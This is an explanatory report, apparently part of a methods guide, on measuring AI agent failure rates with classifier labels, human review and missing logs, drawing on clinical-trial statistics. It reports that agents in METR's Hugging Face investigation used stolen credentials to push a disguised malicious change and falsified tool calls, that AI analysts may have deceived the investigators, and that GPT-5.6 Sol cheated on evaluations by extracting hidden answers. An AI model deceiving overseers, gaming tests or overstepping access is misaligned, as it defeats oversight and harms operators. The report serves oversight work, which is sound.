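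MIT then rewrote the instructions for the AI Act levels, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications. MIT developed and tested the new wording on the same ten cases, so the improvement may not carry over to others. It plans to hold back a separate set of human-reviewed incidents to check this. Opus 4.6 also gave the same answer to a repeated question 94 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the least consistent model. Its labels are therefore reproducible, though they could still be wrong.

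Another set of labelled traces uses Cemri and colleagues' list of 14 failure types. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, OpenAI's o1 model labelled 1,242 traces for the presence or absence of each type, and its kappa with human experts was 0.77. That is good agreement, though somewhat below the 0.88 that the human annotators reached after several rounds of discussion.

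Kappa alone isn't enough to correct a failure rate. Suppose 10 per cent of runs are failures. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.975 has a kappa of 0.77 and flags 10.3 per cent of runs. Another with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.95 has the same kappa but flags 14.1 per cent. Anyone who publishes labels from a classifier should therefore also publish its sensitivity and specificity for each category.

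### What went wrong with METR's AI analysts

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long and the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. Twelve searches covered the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving humans. For every relevant entry, the model wrote an explanation, a subcategory where one applied, and an importance rating from 1 to 5 with a justification. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions.

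Some of the errors were factual. One analyst agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour produced many claims that did not hold up when checked.

The searches also missed incidents. The first search for deception missed the agents' falsified tool calls, and even the later search aimed at tampering missed some. METR thinks this later search missed them mostly because the falsification was complex and happened in background processes that the classifier had trouble following. A model told to look for something as broad as "deception" may not look for a technique that nobody has described to it.

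METR also found that the GPT-5.6 Sol analysts often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, and described it in a way that made it look like routine diagnostics. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

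A classifier that accepts an agent's excuses will systematically undercount misconduct, most severely where the agent argues well. METR worries that its anecdotes may understate the agents' deception, or exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. One test for this undercounting is to run the classifier on the same traces with and without the agent's written reasoning. If many verdicts change from "failure" to "no failure" when the reasoning is included, a person should check whether it contained evidence or only a justification.

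The classifiers also had trouble telling similar categories apart. One of them, built on the related model GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the agents' messages by project. It was very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two groups. This was sensible because the data could not support the distinction, but it means the chart does not show how much effort went into each.

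METR also warns of possible deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack and had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be out of scope. The investigators saw no specific case in which an analyst lied, but they could not rule out that the model had lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture, and they were not confident that they would have caught it.

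A deceptive classifier would undermine the usual ways of measuring its errors, which assume that a classifier that finds 80 per cent of failures in a test set will find about 80 per cent elsewhere. Such a model might perform well when it recognises a test and badly on transcripts that implicate similar models. It would help to use a model from another developer for part of the work and to secretly mix transcripts with known misconduct into the real ones, though neither precaution is conclusive.

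METR judges that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI analysts, though it believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. Even with the analysts' help, the investigators ran short of reading time. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had little time to use the final results of three of the twelve searches.

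### Correcting a flagged rate

When a classifier's error rates are known, a short calculation turns the share of runs it flags into an estimate of the true failure rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let π be the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The classifier flags a share Se of the real failures and a share 1 − Sp of the sound runs, so

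flagged rate = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

flagged rate = π × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp),

and solving for π gives

π = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose a classifier flags 12 per cent of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected estimate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3 per cent. The next table shows how this estimate changes with other error rates.

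| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 14.7% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| 0.95 | 10.8% | 9.3% | 8.2% |
| 0.90 | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.85 | −5.5% | −4.6% | −4.0% |

Lowering the specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the estimate from 9.3 to 2.9 per cent, while the same change in sensitivity would barely affect it. Most runs are sound, so if the classifier wrongly flags a slightly larger share of them, those errors can account for most of the flags. The negative rates in the last row are impossible. A classifier with a specificity of 0.85 would flag about 15 per cent of runs even if none had failed, so a flagged rate of 12 per cent would mean that the specificity was wrong for these runs or that the sample was too small.

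A company therefore needs many sound runs in its reference set. If it has 100 and the classifier correctly labels 95 of them as sound, Wilson's formula gives a range of about 0.89 to 0.98 for the specificity. The corrected failure rate could then be from 1.2 to 12.6 per cent, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. With 1,000 sound runs, 950 of them correctly labelled, that range narrows to between 7.4 and 10.7 per cent.

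More reference cases won't help if they differ from the runs the company wants to measure. Error rates from short traces may not hold for long ones, and rates from last year's agent may not hold for this year's. The correction also produces only an overall rate, so it can't identify which flagged runs are false alarms.

### Adding a random sample of human rulings

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the need for error rates from elsewhere. The classifier labels every run, and people rule on a random sample of the same runs. The sample shows how far the classifier's count is off, and the analyst adjusts the full count by that amount:

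estimate = share flagged in all runs + (share of failures in the sample − share flagged in the sample).

Suppose the classifier flags 12 per cent of 10,000 runs, and people check a random sample of 500 of those runs. They find 52 real failures. The classifier had flagged 42 of these, along with 24 runs that had not failed, so it flagged 66 runs in the sample, 14 too many. That is an overcount of 2.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 12.0 − 2.8, or 9.2 per cent.

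The company could have ignored the classifier and used the human rulings alone, which give 52/500, or 10.4 per cent. But the classifier flagged 13.2 per cent of the sample and only 12 per cent of all runs, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many failures. Prediction-powered inference uses that information. It can also give the classifier less weight:

estimate = share of failures in the sample + *w* × (share flagged in all runs − share flagged in the sample).

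With *w* = 1, this is the same as the first formula, and with *w* = 0 the classifier has no effect. The best weight depends on how closely the flags follow the human rulings, and for these numbers it is about 0.58.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human rulings alone | 10.4% | ± 2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, *w* = 1 | 9.2% | ± 2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, *w* = 0.58 | 9.7% | ± 2.0 points |

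The weighted estimate is as precise as one from nearly 900 human rulings alone, so the classifier has saved the company almost 400 checks. If the classifier were useless, its best weight would be close to zero, and the company would have lost very little by including it. Even a biased or deceptive classifier can't bias the result much as long as the sample is random and the human rulings are right. The people making those rulings shouldn't rely on the classifier's summaries, though, because they may repeat its mistakes.

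The formula still can't correct for failures that left no sign in the record, because the classifier and the reviewers will both miss them.

### When people check only the flagged runs

Many teams skip the random sample and have people check whatever the classifier flags. This works well for finding failures, but it undercounts them. For example, if 10,000 runs include 933 real failures, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 will flag about 747 of the failures and 453 sound runs. If people check all 1,200 flagged runs correctly, they will confirm 747 failures and report a rate of 7.5 per cent. They will miss the other 186 failures, which are among the 8,800 unflagged runs.

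Checking only flagged runs also distorts estimates of the classifier's accuracy, a problem that medical statisticians call verification bias. Every failure people confirm is then one the classifier caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100 per cent. Checking a sample of the unflagged runs helps only if the analyst accounts for the fraction sampled. Suppose that people also check a random 440 of the 8,800 unflagged runs, or one in 20, and find nine failures.

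| | Simple count of checked runs | Each unflagged run counted 20 times | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 747/756 = 98.8% | 747/927 = 80.6% | 80% |
| Specificity | 431/884 = 48.8% | 8,620/9,073 = 95.0% | 95% |
| Failures in 10,000 runs | 756 | 927 | 933 |

Each unflagged run in the sample represents 20 unflagged runs, so the nine failures represent about 180. Without that weighting, the classifier looks almost perfect at catching failures and very poor at clearing sound runs. Nine failures in 440 sampled runs are consistent with about 95 to 340 failures among all the unflagged runs, which puts the overall failure rate between 8.4 and 10.9 per cent.

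A pipeline that sends only doubtful cases to people has a similar flaw, because nobody sees the classifier's confident mistakes. METR's follow-up work had a similar weakness, since the agents mainly read entries that a search had picked out. A company can avoid the problem by having people review a small random sample of all runs, including those the classifier confidently passed. These reviewers should not know which runs the classifier flagged.

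### Testing a classifier with deleted evidence

A classifier's error rates on complete traces understate its error rates on incomplete ones. A company can measure the difference by taking runs with full traces and well-established verdicts, deleting parts of the traces in the patterns that occur in real records, and comparing the classifier's verdicts before and after. The experiment proposed earlier for human reviewers works the same way, but a classifier can easily judge hundreds of versions of each trace.

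*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of AI agents, gives some reason to expect errors from judge models. About 75 per cent of the failures it recorded were silent, meaning the run finished without an error message. It also describes how a judge model given only the final answer and the history may pass a failed run because the right answer appears somewhere in the trace. Different judge models sometimes gave the same outcome different labels. This evidence concerns the information available to a judge, but *MAESTRO* did not delete parts of traces to obtain it.

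The deletions should resemble the gaps in real records. The company can use its inventories of past cases to work out how often a restart removed a stretch of activity, a transcript stopped early, or a log kept a database call without the query, and then create those gaps in the same proportions. Some versions should mark the gap and others should close it up without a mark, because real records contain both. The company should also run the classifier several times on the unchanged traces, since some verdicts will change by chance.

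These invented results come from 50 real failures and 150 sound runs.

| Traces | Failures flagged | Failures called "undetermined" | Failures called "no failure" | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 40-minute gap at a random point | 35 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| 40-minute gap before a restart | 25 | 6 | 19 | 8 |

In the last row, sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.50. This could happen if the action that causes the failure often also crashes the container, and the restart erases the evidence. The six "undetermined" verdicts are reasonable, but the rise in "no failure" verdicts from 10 to 19 suggests the classifier is treating missing evidence as evidence that nothing went wrong.

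The company can use the lower sensitivity in the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the classifier flags 9 per cent of the runs with a restart gap, the sensitivity from complete traces gives a corrected rate of 0.04/0.75, or 5.3 per cent. The measured sensitivity of 0.50 gives 0.04/0.45, or 8.9 per cent. Without the deletion test, the company would conclude that runs with gaps fail much less often than they do.

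Deleting part of a trace doesn't fully reproduce a real loss of evidence. According to METR, the container resets at OpenAI also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. After a reset like that, the agent can't mention what it did during the gap, but in an edited trace it may later write "I have already dropped the old table" and reveal what was deleted. A more realistic test would force restarts during trial runs while a separate machine kept a full copy of the trace. The company would then have real gaps and a record of what happened in them.

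The missing invoices would make a useful trial case. The surviving trace contains no command that deletes the invoices table, so a classifier limited to the labels "failure" and "no failure" would probably output "no failure". If the company added the server's command log to the input and allowed the label "undetermined", the classifier could flag the deletion at 14:31 for a person to examine. It could also search the agent's other runs for deleted tables that the agent had not created.

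## Estimating failure rates when some cases cannot be decided

Reviewers may have to leave an incident undetermined because its records are incomplete, and a company that runs many agents will collect many such cases in a year. Suppose one agent has been involved in 400 suspected incidents. Reviewers have decided 300 of them and found 60 failures, and the other 100 are undetermined. The share of the 400 that were failures could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if none of the undetermined cases were failures, to 40 per cent, if all of them were.

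The failure rate here is the share of suspected incidents that were actual failures, so it leaves out failures that nobody reported. We assume that every definite ruling is correct, but a company that relies on a classifier for these rulings would first have to correct for the classifier's errors.

### Why verdicts go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the loss depends on. Verdicts are **missing completely at random** if the loss has nothing to do with the case, as when a storage fault wipes one log in four whatever the agent was doing. *Medical records based post-marketing safety evaluation of rare events with uncertain status* (Cao, LaVange and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar case in a safety study of RotaTeq, an infant vaccine, where administrative problems kept some medical charts from the reviewers for several months. When verdicts are missing completely at random,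 dropping the undecided cases only makes the sample smaller, and the company can report 60/300, or 20 per cent.

Verdicts are **missing at random** if whether a verdict is missing depends only on observed information. The name is confusing because the missing verdicts can follow a strong pattern. For example, most of them could come from crashed runs. They would still be missing at random if the loss depended only on whether a run crashed, and the company's monitoring system recorded that even when the log was gone.

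| | Failures | No failure | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 20 | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| Did not crash | 40 | 220 | 20 | 280 |
| All | 60 | 240 | 100 | 400 |

Of the undecided runs, 80 per cent crashed, compared with 13 per cent of the decided ones. Crashed runs also fail more often. Half of the decided ones were failures, against 15 per cent of the runs that did not crash. The 20 per cent figure is therefore too low, because it comes mostly from runs that kept going. If the undecided crashed runs failed as often as the decided ones, about 40 of the 80 were failures. The same reasoning gives about 3 of the 20 that did not crash. The rate is then

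(60 + 40 + 3.1)/400 = 25.8%.

Verdicts are **missing not at random** if, even among runs that all crashed, whether a verdict is missing depends on what it would have been. This is a serious concern with AI agents because a crash that destroys the log is often the failure itself. An agent that deletes the wrong directory, for example, may also delete its own log. If the container instead runs out of memory, most of the log may survive, and reviewers can conclude that the agent was not at fault.

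The company can rule out the first kind of loss by comparing crash rates, as above, but it cannot tell the other two apart from the same records. Here are two possible histories of the 120 crashed runs.

| | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 80 undecided | 40 | 70 |
| Share of failures that reviewers could decide | 20 of 60 (33%) | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Share of sound runs that reviewers could decide | 20 of 60 (33%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
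| Failure rate across all 400 incidents | 25.8% | 33.3% |

Both histories leave the company with the same data: 20 failures, 20 sound runs and 80 blanks. Any statistic it calculates from those data will be the same in both, so no test can tell the histories apart. *Missing Data*, a guide from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), notes that analysts usually can't check their assumptions about why data are missing, so it recommends examining how much the conclusions change under different assumptions.

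Recording more about each run can make the "missing at random" assumption more believable. If the monitoring system also records memory use and the agent's permissions, the company can compare crashed runs that are more alike. It still has to assume that nothing else connects the failures with the lost logs.

### Bounds and the tipping point

The simplest way to avoid that assumption is to calculate the rate at both extremes, which requires only the three counts. The rate is 60/400, or 15 per cent, if none of the undecided cases was a failure, and 160/400, or 40 per cent, if all of them were.

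Clinical researchers often report only one end of the range. Cao and colleagues call the lower count "confirmed events only" and the upper count "unrefuted events", and warn that the first underestimates the true rate and the second overestimates it. ASCEND, a large trial run by mail, used the upper count. *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials* explains that the trial included patient-reported events that reviewers could neither confirm nor refute for lack of information. The reasoning was that a few misclassified events hardly affect a comparison between treatments if the reviewers are blinded. This reasoning doesn't apply to the rate itself, and the paper accepts that the approach may not suit outcomes that patients report badly.

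When one agent keeps better logs than another, dropping the undecided cases can distort a comparison, as can counting them all as failures or all as non-failures. If a second agent has 400 suspected incidents, of which reviewers decided 380 and found 95 failures, its failure rate among decided cases is 25 per cent, compared with the first agent's 20. But its bounds run from 23.8 to 28.8 per cent, entirely inside the first agent's range of 15 to 40, so reviewers can't tell which agent is worse without knowing more about the first agent's 100 undecided cases.

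Many decisions depend only on whether the rate reaches some limit. The tipping point is the number of failures among the undecided cases at which the decision changes. If the company has promised to withdraw the agent when 30 per cent of suspected incidents prove to be failures, the limit is 120 failures out of 400. Reviewers have already found 60, so the tipping point is 60 failures among the 100 undecided cases.

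Sixty failures is more than the 43 expected from the crash pattern, but not absurdly more. If 3 of the 60 come from runs that did not crash, the other 57 must come from the 80 that did. That is a failure rate of 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent among the crashed runs that reviewers could decide. An engineer who knows how the logs were lost can say whether a difference of that size is believable. This question is easier than whether the verdicts are missing at random, and answering it requires no statistics.

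A weak assumption can also narrow the bounds. If crashes that destroy logs are at least as bad as crashes that don't, the undecided runs failed at least as often as similar decided ones. The lower bound then rises from 15 to about 25.8 per cent, and the upper bound stays at 40 per cent.

### Weighting the decided cases

Inverse-probability weighting is another way to calculate the crash-adjusted figure. It uses decided cases to represent similar undecided ones, rather than guessing what happened in the undecided cases. The analyst first estimates the chance that reviewers could decide each kind of case, then weights each decided case by one divided by that chance.

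| Runs | Share decided | Weight | Failures found | Failures after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 40 of 120 | 3.00 | 20 | 60.0 |
| Did not crash | 260 of 280 | 1.08 | 40 | 43.1 |

Reviewers could decide only one in three crashed runs, so each decided crashed run counts three times. The weighted total is 103.1 failures, which again gives a failure rate of 25.8 per cent.

The two methods give the same estimate here because crash status is the only variable. With many variables they can differ, because weighting requires a model of how verdicts get lost, while filling in missing verdicts requires a model of which runs fail. A company often understands its logging system better than it understands its agents, which is a good reason to consider weighting.

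*Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* describes this weighting procedure for clinical trials and fits a separate model of data loss for each treatment group. A company comparing two agents should also fit a separate model for each agent, because a crash may destroy one agent's logs but not the other's.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the weighted estimate depends heavily on 40 crashed runs. One extra failure among them would raise it by three quarters of a percentage point. The 95 per cent margin of error is 4.5 percentage points when the undecided cases are dropped and about 5.8 points after weighting.

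The problem grows as decided cases become rarer. If reviewers could decide only 6 of the 120 crashed runs, each would count 20 times, and if they could decide none, weighting would be impossible for that group. *PRISM-AD quantifies clinical and genetic contributions to cognitive risk prediction* reports some common precautions: grouping visits by study and age band, using the whole study's figures for groups with fewer than 50 visits, and capping weights at 10. No known weight needed the cap. A cap stops one strange case from dominating the result, but it also brings back some of the bias that the weights were meant to remove.

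### Cases that are only waiting for a ruling

Medical statisticians developed much of the work on estimating rates with undecided cases for events that a committee has not yet reviewed. In the CARS trial, which followed patients after a heart attack, a safety board needed current results while a blinded committee was still reviewing reported events. *Adjusting Survival Analysis for the Presence of Unadjudicated Study Events* (Cook, 2000) used the committee's past rulings to predict the pending ones. If the committee had confirmed 70 per cent of similar events, a pending one counted as 0.7 of an event.

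Patients with several pending events need more care, because the trial counted only the first confirmed one. Suppose a patient's first event has a 0.6 chance of confirmation and the second a 0.5 chance. The second counts only if the committee rejects the first, so it adds 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the patient contributes 0.8 of an event in total. The same rule would work for an agent's run that contains two suspicious commands. After the committee finished, the final analysis agreed with Cook's adjusted interim analysis.

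In 2004, Cook and Kosorok showed mathematically that, if the confirmation probabilities are correct, the method's estimates approach the true values as the trial grows, and its tests of the difference between treatments are valid. They suggested estimating the probabilities by logistic regression on events the committee had already decided, and illustrated the procedure with data from CARS and from a trial of an antibiotic against heart disease.

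But cases decided quickly may differ from those decided slowly. Buchardt, Furrer and Sandqvist (2023), in *Estimation for Multistate Models Subject to Reporting Delays and Incomplete Event Adjudication*, note that both earlier papers assume, perhaps implicitly, that later information doesn't affect the chance of confirming an event. They also warn against estimating that chance from completed rulings alone. Doing so was harmless in Cook and Kosorok's application, where the committee met rarely and cleared its whole backlog each time, so a long wait meant only that the next meeting was far off. It is a problem in disability insurance, where staff rule on claims continuously and difficult claims take longer. Rejected claimants can also reapply.

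AI companies probably resemble the insurers, because an engineer can clear an obvious false alarm in minutes. Suppose reviewers decided 250 of the 300 decided cases within a week and found 40 failures among them, or 16 per cent. The other 50 took over a month and included 20 failures, or 40 per cent. If the 100 undecided cases are like the slow ones, about 40 of them are failures and the overall rate is 25 per cent. Applying the average failure rate of all 300 decided cases to the undecided ones would instead give an overall rate of 20 per cent.

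Analysts can also wait for rulings before counting recent cases. If no ruling ever takes more than three months, leaving out the latest three months of data removes the bias, though Buchardt and colleagues note that this wastes data and can hide recent trends. Waiting doesn't help when a log no longer exists. Cook could check his predictions against the committee's final rulings, but a company with 80 destroyed logs may never learn how accurate its predictions were.

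In Cao and colleagues' simulations, their comparison test performed nearly as well when reviewers had decided about half the events as when they had decided 90 per cent. With six true events and only 20 per cent decided, it had less than a 10 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The method assumes that undecided events are as likely to be real as decided ones, so it would give 20 per cent for the 400 incidents. Its good performance at 50 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform when records are missing because something went wrong.

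### Multiple imputation from reviewers' probabilities

Reviewers who decline to rule can still state a probability, as they did for the missing invoices. Multiple imputation turns these probabilities into a failure rate with a margin of error. In each round, the company draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every undecided case and counts the case as a failure if the number is below its stated probability. The invoices case, at 0.56, would count as a failure in about 56 rounds out of 100. The company calculates the failure rate across all cases in each round, then averages the rates.

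An estimate of the failure rate shouldn't round each case's probability of failure to the nearer verdict. If reviewers assigned a probability of 0.45 to each of 80 crashed runs, rounding would count none of them as failures, although about 36 probably were.

Suppose the reviewers give 0.50 to each of the 80 crashed runs and 0.15 to each of the other 20. Five rounds might go like this.

| Round | Failures drawn among the 100 | Failure rate |
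|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 24.25% |
| 2 | 48 | 27.00% |
| 3 | 40 | 25.00% |
| 4 | 47 | 26.75% |
| 5 | 43 | 25.75% |

The average is 25.75 per cent. Its uncertainty has two sources, which Donald Rubin's formula combines:

*T* = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*)*B*.

*W* is the ordinary sampling variance, averaged over the rounds. For a rate *r* among *n* cases it is *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*. *B* is the variance of the rates between rounds, which reflects doubt about the undecided cases, and *m* is the number of rounds. The extra 1/*m* allows for having stopped after a few rounds. In squared percentage points, *W* is 4.78 and *B* is 1.34, so

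*T* = 4.78 + 1.2 × 1.34 = 6.39.

The square root is 2.53, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5.0 points. An analyst who filled in the undecided cases once and treated them as known would have reported a margin of 4.3 points.

The 5.0-point margin is itself too small if the reviewers estimated their 0.50 probability from the 40 decided crashed runs, because an estimate from 40 runs is uncertain. In that case, each round should begin by drawing a new probability from the range of values consistent with those 40 runs, a method called proper imputation. With many rounds, this raises *B* to about 3.9 and the margin to 5.8 points, the same as for weighting.

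Which margin to report also depends on the question. If the company wants to know only how many of these 400 incidents were failures, sampling error is irrelevant and *W* is left out of the calculation. The margin is then about 3.9 points, and the chance that the failure rate reached the 30 per cent limit is about 2 per cent. If the company wants the agent's underlying rate, which is what matters for next year, the interval runs from 20 to 31.6 per cent and includes the limit. Both answers assume that the verdicts are missing at random.

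In 2020, statisticians applied multiple imputation to PARADIGM-HF, a trial that compared a new heart failure drug, sacubitril-valsartan, with enalapril. They took 339 events that the committee had rejected and treated them as possibly real. Of these, 161 were in the enalapril group and 178 in the sacubitril-valsartan group. No cardiologists reassessed the events, so the statisticians tried three rules for assigning each event a probability of being real.

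| Rule | How it assigned probabilities | Result compared with the committee's rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the original finding | A random number from 0 to 1 for enalapril; the same divided by 1.35 for the new drug | Same hazard ratio, smaller standard error, smaller *p* value |
| Treat both groups alike | A random number from 0 to 1 in both groups | Higher hazard ratio, smaller standard error, larger *p* value |
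| Use the reviewers' votes | Share of reviewers who had judged the event real | Smaller standard error, larger *p* value |

The first rule adds about 80 events to the enalapril group and 66 to the new drug's group, while the second adds about 80 and 89. The statisticians used the first rule in their main analysis and concluded that imputation gives trials more power. But they chose 1.35 so that the doubtful events would show the same benefit as the confirmed ones, so much of the extra precision comes from an assumption about the drug. The rule based on votes is more convincing because it uses evidence about each event, and under it the finding was less significant than in the original analysis.

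An AI company could make the same mistake by assuming that its new agent's advantage among decided cases also holds among undecided ones. Imputing the undecided cases would then reproduce that advantage with a narrower margin of error.

### Reviewers who are too sure

The accuracy of imputed rates depends on the stated probabilities, though these don't have to be right in every case. *Expert Kaplan-Meier Estimation* (Bladt and Furrer, 2022) studies a similar problem in disability insurance, where staff sometimes close a claim because the person seems to have recovered, and it later reopens. It adds experts' judgements about which closures were real to a Kaplan-Meier curve, a standard estimate of how many people have had an event by each point in time. As data accumulate, the curve approaches the truth if the experts' judgements match the real number of events on average, since individual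 mistakes can cancel out.

Suppose each of the 100 undecided cases among the 400 incidents has a 43 per cent chance of being a failure. A reviewer who picks 43 of them at random and labels them failures will misclassify roughly 49 cases, but the overall failure rate will be about right. Those labels would still be useless for deciding whether to blame an agent for the missing invoices.

Errors that lean one way don't cancel. Bladt and Dinesen (2025), in *Nonparametric Survival Estimation with Contaminated and Adjudicated Events*, show that they leave a bias that more data cannot remove, and that analysts can calculate if they know how the experts err. One of their examples is an expert somewhere between perfect judgement and believing every reported event:

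stated probability = (1 − *k*) + *k* × true probability.

When *k* is 1 the expert is perfect, and when it is 0 the expert accepts every case as a failure. If *k* is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.43, the expert states a probability of 0.715. That would add 71.5 failures to the 60 and put the estimated rate at 32.9 per cent, above the limit, although the true rate is about 25.8 per cent. The company would then withdraw the agent because its reviewers overestimated the probability of failure.

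Overconfidence can also make the margin of error too small without changing the estimated rate. Suppose each of the 80 crashed runs really has a 0.5 chance of being a failure, but reviewers assign 0.9 to half of them and 0.1 to the rest. The average is still 0.5, but the rounds will vary much less, so *B* will be less than half what it should be.

The best way to check reviewers' probabilities is to compare them with the outcomes of cases that later evidence settles. If reviewers gave 50 cases a 0.9 probability of being failures and only 35 proved to be, the company can replace later ratings of 0.9 with 0.7. Bladt and Dinesen similarly suggest estimating the probabilities from historical data in which the mistakes were eventually discovered. The correction may not fit cases that are never settled, because those are probably harder to judge.

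### Shifting the imputed risk

The company can also include the suspicion about lost logs in its calculation. It starts with the probabilities from the crash pattern and multiplies the odds of failure in every undecided case by a chosen factor. A failure probability of *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so doubling the odds from 1 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.67.

| Odds multiplied by | Failure rate in undecided crashed runs | Overall failure rate |
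|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 22.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 25.8% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 75% | 31.8% |

The failure rate reaches 30 per cent when the multiplier is about 2.1. This is the same tipping point, expressed as how much worse the runs without logs would have to be than similar runs with logs.

Medical trials make the same kind of adjustment to the risk of an event after a patient leaves the study. *A Comparison of Approaches for Missing Outcome Data in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Bellavia and Murphy, 2024) tested it on DECLARE-TIMI 58, a trial of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin with 17,160 patients. About 8 per cent had stopped because of adverse events. Assuming that these patients' later risk was about 39 per cent lower than that of similar patients gave a hazard ratio of 0.93 for major heart events, the same as in the trial's own analysis. Standard imputation,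 which assumes no difference, gave 0.94.

In simulations with far more dropouts (the slides give both 40 and 50 per cent), the gap widened to 0.93 versus 0.90. Their later paper with Guo, *Multiple Imputation Approaches for Missing Time-to-Event Outcomes with Informative Censoring* (2025), concludes that imputation matters most when follow-up is long and many losses may depend on the outcome. These results are hazard ratios, in which errors common to both groups can partly cancel, so they offer limited reassurance to a company estimating a single agent's failure rate with a quarter of its cases undecided.

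The multiplier is hard to choose. Wang, Frederich and Mancuso (2023), in *Imputation of Missing Data for Time-to-Event Endpoints Using Retrieved Dropouts*, observe that nobody has proposed a rule for choosing it, and that worst-case assumptions about all missing patients are also hard to justify. They instead use the known outcomes of patients who stopped taking the drug but stayed in the study to predict what happened to those who left altogether.

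The closest counterpart for an agent is a log that was lost and later recovered. Suppose investigators find disk copies of the logs for 16 of the 80 undecided crashed runs, and 11 of those runs prove to be failures. If the other 64 failed at the same rate, 69 per cent, the overall failure rate would be 29.5 per cent, just under the limit and well above 25.8. Sixteen is a small sample, and recovered logs may come from milder crashes. But unlike the 40 decided crashed runs, these 16 are direct evidence about runs whose logs were lost.

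Changing the assumption about undecided cases shouldn't add information to the analysis. If the company assumes that every undecided case was a failure, all rounds of imputation are identical and *B*, the variance between them, is zero, just as it would be if someone had read the missing logs. For trials, Atkinson (2019) develops methods that keep the share of information lost to missing data the same when the assumption changes.

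### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

A dispute over scoring can produce an even wider range of estimates than missing evidence. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it submitted exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

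| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

This looks a lot like the estimates of 15, 20 and 40 per cent for the 400 incidents. In both cases, counting the contested results one way gives the lowest figure, counting them the other way gives the highest, and dropping them gives a figure in between.

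The METR example only partly resembles the 400 incidents. Everyone agrees on what counts as a failure in those incidents, but nobody knows whether 100 of them meet the definition. A recovered log could settle each one. METR already knew how the model got its result in the cheating attempts it had detected, and had to decide how to score them. More evidence about those runs would not narrow the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours. The lower figure credits only work done within the rules and the higher one credits any way of passing, so they measure different things and are not bounds on a single true value.

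Scoring all runs with cheating as failures, and then all as successes, comes closer to giving real bounds if the question is what the model could have done honestly. Whether it would have solved those tasks without cheating is unknown, and the two scorings cover the extremes. Even then, the range isn't guaranteed to contain the true value. METR may have missed some cheating, and a time horizon comes from a curve fitted across tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't have the strict arithmetic limits of a simple count.

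Dropping the runs was the worst choice here, though it may sound the most neutral. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Weighting the remaining runs could not have helped, because those tasks had none.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged the model on other evidence, including OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. That was reasonable. If a result depends this heavily on the scoring rule, the evaluator should publish the result under each rule and say which rule it chose before testing, as METR did by identifying its standard method.

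### When to use bounds and when to use a model

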